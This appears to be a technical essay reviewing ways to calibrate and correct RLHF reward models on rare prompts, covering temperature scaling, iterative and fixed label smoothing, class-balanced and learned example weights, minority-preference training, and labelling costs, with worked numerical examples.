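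Multicalibration can reverse a ranking. If 90% confidence in some slice goes with 40% accuracy, the procedure replaces 90% with 40%, so the other answer is now preferred. However, the corrected probabilities for pairs may not correspond to any set of scores. Suppose answer A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, so A leads C by 2. If a correction halves margins of 1 but leaves margins of 2 alone, A leads B by 0.5 and B leads C by 0.5, but A still leads C by 2. No three scores can produce those margins, because A's lead over C would have to be 1. The quantile method of Chakraborty and colleagues has the same problem. A temperature that depends only on the prompt avoids it, because every score for that prompt is divided by the same number.

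Such a temperature does affect reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty of strength β, the objective for a prompt becomes

score / T − β × KL = (1/T) × (score − Tβ × KL)

The best policy is therefore the same as with the original scores and a penalty T times as strong. If T is the same for every prompt, a developer could get the same result by raising β. With a separate temperature for each slice, training changes the policy less on prompts where the reward model is less reliable. On the rare slice, with T = 3.5 and β = 1, a margin of 2.2 would multiply the odds of the higher-scored answer by 1.9 instead of 9.

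In the earlier example of a worthless answer with a score of 6, dividing the scores by 3.5 reduces that answer's share of the output from 69% to 5% and raises the average true reward from 0.23 to 0.54. But when the scores are correct, the same division lowers the average true reward from 0.73 to 0.57, because the policy learns less from them.

Because one network learns from all the prompts, the factor 1/T in front of the brackets also reduces the influence of rare prompts on the shared updates. Dividing the scores by 3.5 makes each rare prompt count less than a third as much. A developer who wants gentler optimisation on rare prompts without reducing their influence can multiply the penalty by T instead of dividing the scores.

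With GRPO, dividing the scores by T has no effect, because standardising them removes any common factor. The developer would have to divide the standardised scores by T instead, or raise the penalty on rare prompts. If training uses no penalty, dividing the standardised scores slows learning on rare prompts but doesn't change which answers the policy eventually learns to prefer.

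## Changing the training data and the loss

Temperature scaling can lower a reward model's confidence in a wrong ranking, but it can't reverse the ranking. To change which answer scores higher, a developer has to relabel or reweight the training comparisons, or add new ones.

### Letting the model soften its own labels

Zhu and colleagues, whose three-option example showed how one comparison can produce an infinite margin, also propose a remedy, iterative data smoothing. Each comparison starts with a label of 1 if the first answer won and 0 if it lost. Every round of training then has two steps:

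1. Update the reward model on the current labels.
2. Move each label towards the model's prediction: new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × σ(margin).

Here β is the speed at which labels change, not the strength of a KL penalty. The margin moves quickly on a prompt with many comparisons, so the model fits the labels before they change much. With few comparisons, the margin hardly moves, and the labels drift towards the model's initial prediction of one half.

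Suppose a model can set the margins for two prompts independently. The common prompt has 1,000 comparisons, of which answer A won 700. The rare prompt has one, which A won. Let β be 0.7, the value Zhu and colleagues used for language models, and let each comparison move the margin by 0.004 times the gap between its label and the predicted probability. In the first round, the common margin rises by 1,000 × 0.004 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.8, which gives A a probability of 69%. The rare margin rises by only 0.004 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.002. The rare label then drops to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. These are the first three rounds:

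| Round | Common prompt, average label | Common prompt, predicted | Rare prompt, label | Rare prompt, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 69% | 0.65 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 69% | 0.55 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.69 | 69% | 0.51 | 50% |

After that, almost nothing changes. With ordinary training, confidence on the rare prompt would also stay near 50% for a while, but the margin would keep growing, and confidence would reach 95% after about 5,200 rounds.

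Zhu and colleagues prove that their method eventually makes all scores equal, so developers would have to stop training before then. But the proof assumes the same confidence in the recorded winner for every comparison of a pair, whichever answer won. In the algorithm as written, each comparison has its own label, and the scores stop changing whenever the labels match the predictions. This can happen at any margin, and here it happens at 69%.

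The paper tested the method on a version of its example with 10 or 20 options and only 60 comparisons. With ordinary training, the loss on new comparisons began to rise, while with smoothing it fell until training converged. Policies optimised against the smoothed scores found the best option, and those optimised against the ordinary scores got worse. The test used a single random seed, and the outcome depends heavily on which comparisons are in the sample.

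In the language-model experiments described earlier, ordinary reward models overfitted and policies trained against them got worse. The smoothed reward models kept improving, and so did the true quality of policies trained against them. On a second dataset, of summaries, ordinary training hardly lowered accuracy, but policies trained against the two kinds of reward model still differed clearly in quality. The loss in these tests penalises overconfidence, but the paper reports no separate calibration error and no results for rare prompts.

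### Fixed smoothing, and what both methods miss

Ordinary label smoothing replaces every 1 with 1 − ε and every 0 with ε, and leaves the labels there. With ε = 0.1, no prediction that fits the labels can exceed 90%. The table compares the probabilities that each method settles on, using the same step sizes as before:

| Comparisons | No smoothing | Fixed smoothing | Iterative smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
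| 1,000, of which A won 70% | 70% | 66% | 69% |
| 1,000, all won by A | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 100, all won by A | 100% | 90% | 57% |
| 1, won by A | 100% | 90% | 50% |

Fixed smoothing treats one label like a thousand unanimous ones, so a single label that came out by chance still produces 90% confidence. Iterative smoothing takes the amount of data into account, but it can overcorrect. A hundred unanimous labels are strong evidence that A is better, so the 57% confidence it gives A is far too low. Different step sizes would change the 57% figure, and a real reward model would also learn about the rare prompt from similar prompts.

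*GRAM* (2025) tested fixed smoothing on a reward model that takes both answers as input and predicts which is better. Accuracy on two tests was 68.4% and 82.1% without smoothing, 69.1% and 82.5% with standard smoothing, and 70.6% and 83.6% with a version adapted to the Bradley-Terry model. These accuracy gains don't show whether the model's confidence became more appropriate.

Iterative smoothing has a more serious weakness when the model's prediction for a rare prompt carries over from common ones. Suppose the model has learned from common prompts that answer A has a 27% chance of winning, but A is better on this rare prompt, and the only label shows A winning. With β = 0.7, one update changes that label to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.27 = 0.49. The label now slightly favours the wrong answer, and later rounds move it further in that direction. The method is a sensible defence against random errors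 in rare labels, but it can also overwrite a correct label that is the only evidence of the model's mistake.

### Giving rare comparisons more weight

Reweighting does the opposite and strengthens rare labels. Each comparison gets a weight in the training loss, usually 1/n for a slice with n comparisons, so that every slice has the same total influence. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, argue that this weighting is often too strong. Extra examples of a common class repeat what earlier ones showed, so 10,000 examples are worth less than 100 times as much as 100.

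To estimate how much less, they imagine that a class contains N distinct examples. If the examples so far cover E of these, the next one is a repeat with probability E/N. Adding up the expected number of new ones gives the effective number of examples:

E(n) = N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ)

The weight is then 1/E(n) instead of 1/n. Here is what happens to three slices of preference data if N is 1,000:

| Comparisons in slice | Effective number | Weight, inverse frequency | Weight, effective number | Share of total weight: none / inverse frequency / effective number |
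|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 98.9% / 33% / 83% |
| 100 | 95 | 100 | 10.5 | 1.0% / 33% / 9% |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1% / 33% / 8% |

A very large N brings back inverse-frequency weighting, and N = 1 gives every comparison the same weight.

Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) used effective-number weights when training language models on preference pairs to extract information from patients' messages. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by up to 4.4 points. However, the weights were one of four changes, and the models were policies rather than reward models.

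Weighting rare comparisons more heavily helps only if the model can distinguish the rare slice from the common one. If the longer answer wins 70% of 1,000 common comparisons and 30% of 10 rare ones, a model that uses a single margin for both gives the longer answer a 69.6% probability of winning. Counting each rare comparison 100 times lowers that to 50%, which is wrong for both slices. If the model can use a separate margin for each slice, the weights don't change the best fit and only help the model reach it sooner on rare prompts.

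The effect of example weights may disappear with long training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with up to 256 times as much weight on one animal. The weights had a large effect early on, but little after 1,000 epochs. The likely reason is that a network which classifies every training image correctly no longer has to trade errors on one class against errors on the other. Penalising large network parameters restored part of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reported similar results. Developers usually train reward models for only an epoch or two, so example weights should still matter, but how much will depend on when training stops.

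### How extra weight can increase overconfidence

In the smoothing example, short training protected the model from overconfidence on the rare prompt, because three ordinary rounds on its one comparison barely moved the margin. Giving that comparison a weight of 1,000 would remove this protection. The margin would reach 2 after one round, and confidence would reach 94% after three. When 70% of people prefer one answer, a model that follows a single label agrees with a new annotator only 58% of the time, so the model would be overconfident by 36 points.

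Regularisation weakens in the same way. With the penalty that adds half a win to each side, a single label gives 75% confidence. Giving that label a weight of 100 raises the confidence to 100.5/101, or 99.5%, because the loss counts one person's choice as a hundred independent judgments that all agree.

Labels for rare cases may also be less reliable. *CARE* (2026), a paper on image-style classification with long-tailed data, states that rare classes typically have more wrong labels and that training amplifies the resulting errors. Annotators of preference data probably also make more mistakes on unfamiliar subjects, though intuitive judgments of tone or clarity may be less affected.

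Removing the bad labels first is difficult. A common method discards high-loss examples, since a network tends to learn correct labels before wrong ones. *Robust Long-Tailed Learning under Label Noise* (2021) found that this works poorly on long-tailed data. Networks learn common classes first and mistake rare examples for common ones, so correctly labelled rare examples also have a high loss. For the same reason, Cui and colleagues warn that giving more weight to hard examples can favour mislabelled ones.

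### Learning the weights from a trusted sample

A developer can set each training comparison's weight by how much it improves the reward model on a small set of trustworthy comparisons, rather than by its rarity. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, October 2026) describes such a method. All weights start at 1. The method trains the reward model for a while, then calculates how slightly raising each comparison's weight would have changed the loss on the trusted set. It raises the weights of comparisons that help, lowers those of comparisons that hurt, and continues.

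The main training set had about 156,000 comparisons by users of Arena, a website for comparing language models. The trusted set had 6,796 comparisons on science, maths and code, labelled by qualified people or by checking the answers. On a separate test set of the same size, learned weights lowered the loss from 0.663 to 0.557. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted reward model was barely better than guessing. The method also lowered the weights of 10,000 comparisons mixed into the training set that had been flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, without access to the flags.

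The study also shows the risk of relying on too few examples. For comparison, Driss and colleagues used three existing methods to pick the most useful tenth of the training data, and repeated that tenth to keep the amount of training the same. The test losses were 1.02, 1.74 and 1.76, all worse than always predicting 50%. The models were badly overconfident, since shrinking all their margins to zero would have lowered the loss. The researchers suspect that the selected pairs taught the models to judge by length. With one method, the shorter answer had won 81% of the selected pairs, compared with 40% of the full dataset. Training repeatedly on the same few labels may also have contributed.

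Learned weights can also overfit. With a trusted set of 3,000 expert-level comparisons, the first few updates improved the test loss, but later ones made it worse. A developer with 200 labels on a rare slice would need to hold out some of them to decide when to stop.

The paper reports test loss and how well reward models rank language models, but not calibration error, so the lower loss could come from better rankings, better calibration or both. The paper also didn't use a rare slice as the target, although the method would allow it. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) takes a related approach. It uses measurements of how a reward model responds to each training pair to choose weights that reduce biases such as a preference for length.

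### Training on minority preferences

Two papers from June 2026 deal with people whose preferences are rare in the data. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, adapted reward models to annotators from seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. They began with a global reward model and kept only the comparisons on which it disagreed with the country's annotators, since the others would teach it little about that country. Each remaining comparison then got a weight of

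exp(−m/β)

where m is the global model's margin in favour of the answer that the annotator rejected. With β = 1, a disagreement with a margin of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.61, and one with a margin of 3 gets 0.05. The authors reason that a strong disagreement is more likely to be a mistake or an extreme view. These are the average accuracies on all of a country's test comparisons, for two global models:

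| Training on the country's data | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| All comparisons | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Only disagreements | 46.9% | 39.1% |
| Only disagreements, weighted | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| All comparisons, weighted | 61.1% | 63.0% |

Training only on disagreements failed badly. Every example contradicted the model's original ranking, so the model learned to reverse rankings that had been right. Filtering also concentrates labeling mistakes. If a country differs from the global model on 20 of 100 pairs and annotators mislabel 10% of all pairs, the filter keeps 18 real differences and 8 mistakes, which raises the share of wrong labels from 10% to 31%.

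The weights repaired most of the damage. However, compared with ordinary training that used all comparisons, the full method was less than a point better for the older OpenAssistant model and worse for Tülu 3. Tuning the settings raised the results to 63.4% and 61.8%. The weights also depend on the global model being well calibrated. If it inflates a margin from 1 to 3, the weight of a dissenting label falls from 0.37 to 0.05, so its overconfidence would reduce the influence of the labels that could correct it.

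Oh and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration error on pairs. For four countries, they also measured how similar the distribution of scores was to the distribution of survey answers. The similarity rose from 83% to 90% on average, but they had chosen these countries partly because the method had worked best there.

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, studied personalised reward models, which also receive information about the user. They first trained a model on everyone, then trained a copy further on each minority group. Finally, they trained a single model to reproduce the margins of whichever specialist matched the user's group, together with the original labels. The finished model doesn't need to know which group a user belongs to. They tested it on two datasets adapted to contain small groups with unusual preferences:

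| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personalised | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Personalised, minority given more weight | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Personalised, then minority data only | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

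The standard model's 31.5% on DSP is well below chance, as one would expect from a model that applies the majority's taste to everyone. Most of the improvement came from giving the model information about the user. Extra weight helped the minority by another 3 points, but the majority lost 2 points on DSP. PAFO helped the minority slightly more without that loss for the majority.

The paper reports accuracy and measures of inequality between users, but not calibration. This omission is important because PAFO copies the specialists' margins as well as their rankings. A specialist trained on few comparisons may have inflated margins, and the final model would learn that overconfidence.

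### A hypothesis about specialised circuits

All these methods treat the reward model as a black box, whereas *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* proposes examining its internals. It starts from the earlier hypothesis that rare cases depend on dedicated, undertrained circuits (groups of neurons that work together), and draws on evidence that language models have neurons specialised for rare words. This position paper reports no experiments, so there is no evidence yet that reward models have such circuits or that the proposed remedy works.

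The proposal has three phases:

1. **Find the circuits.** Compare each neuron's average activity on rare and common prompts, and group the neurons that are active together on rare ones. Then change their activity artificially to check that they affect the score.
2. **Find the weak ones.** Give each circuit a vulnerability score that is higher if it responds inconsistently to similar prompts, if small changes in its activity have a large effect on the reward, or if few rare prompts activate it.
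3. **Strengthen them.** Generate new examples that activate the weak circuits, penalise variation in their activity, gradually increase the weight of rare examples, and combine several models with different strengths.

The third phase's loss functions compare each score with a target reward, but comparison data contain no such targets, and the paper doesn't explain who would supply them for generated examples. Penalising variation could also make a circuit respond similarly to rare prompts that need different answers. The paper acknowledges that real circuits may overlap and that finding them in large models takes substantial resources.

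The first phase could still be a useful test of whether the suspected circuits specialise in rare prompts. If switching them off lowered accuracy on rare prompts but not on common ones, that would support the hypothesis. If accuracy fell on both, rare and common prompts would probably share most of their features, and targeted repairs would make less sense.

### The cost of more comparisons

Collecting comparisons on rare prompts directly addresses the lack of data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) traces the practice of repeatedly collecting new preferences to a team that used it to fix poor calibration, which the team attributed to a lack of data on high-scoring answers. The objection is that human comparisons are expensive to collect. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) calls them a major bottleneck and proposes creating artificial preference pairs in a language model's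 internal features.

Smoothing and simple reweighting need no new labels and almost no extra computing. Driss and colleagues instead learned the weights, using a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters on datasets of 40,000 and 77,000 comparisons, and got the best result for the money after roughly 50 to 60 GPU-hours. If a GPU-hour costs $3 and a careful comparison $5, 58 GPU-hours cost about as much as 35 comparisons. Computing would cost more with a large model, but they found that weights learned with the small one also improved models of up to 7 billion parameters.

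At those assumed prices, 200 comparisons on one rare slice would cost $1,000, and 200 on each of 1,000 slices would cost $1 million. So it makes sense to buy labels for slices where errors could do serious harm or an audit has found a large gap, and to use cheaper methods elsewhere. Edited pairs can help if the cause is a known shortcut, and uncertainty estimates can help choose what to label. But checking whether any of these methods worked on a rare slice still requires fresh labels from that slice.

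New labels and learned weights also work well together. Driss and colleagues divided a fixed number of science, maths and code comparisons between ordinary training and the trusted set. At every total they tried, they got the best result by using 250 to learn the weights and training on the rest.

Labels from a language model are cheaper than human labels but less reliable. In the same study, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human label 68% of the time. Without learned weights, 110,000 of its labels produced a worse reward model than 45,000 human ones, and combining the two was no better than using the human labels alone. With learned weights, the combination did best. But on rare prompts, a language model's labels may contain the same mistakes the reward model makes, and only a trusted set that includes such prompts would reveal them.
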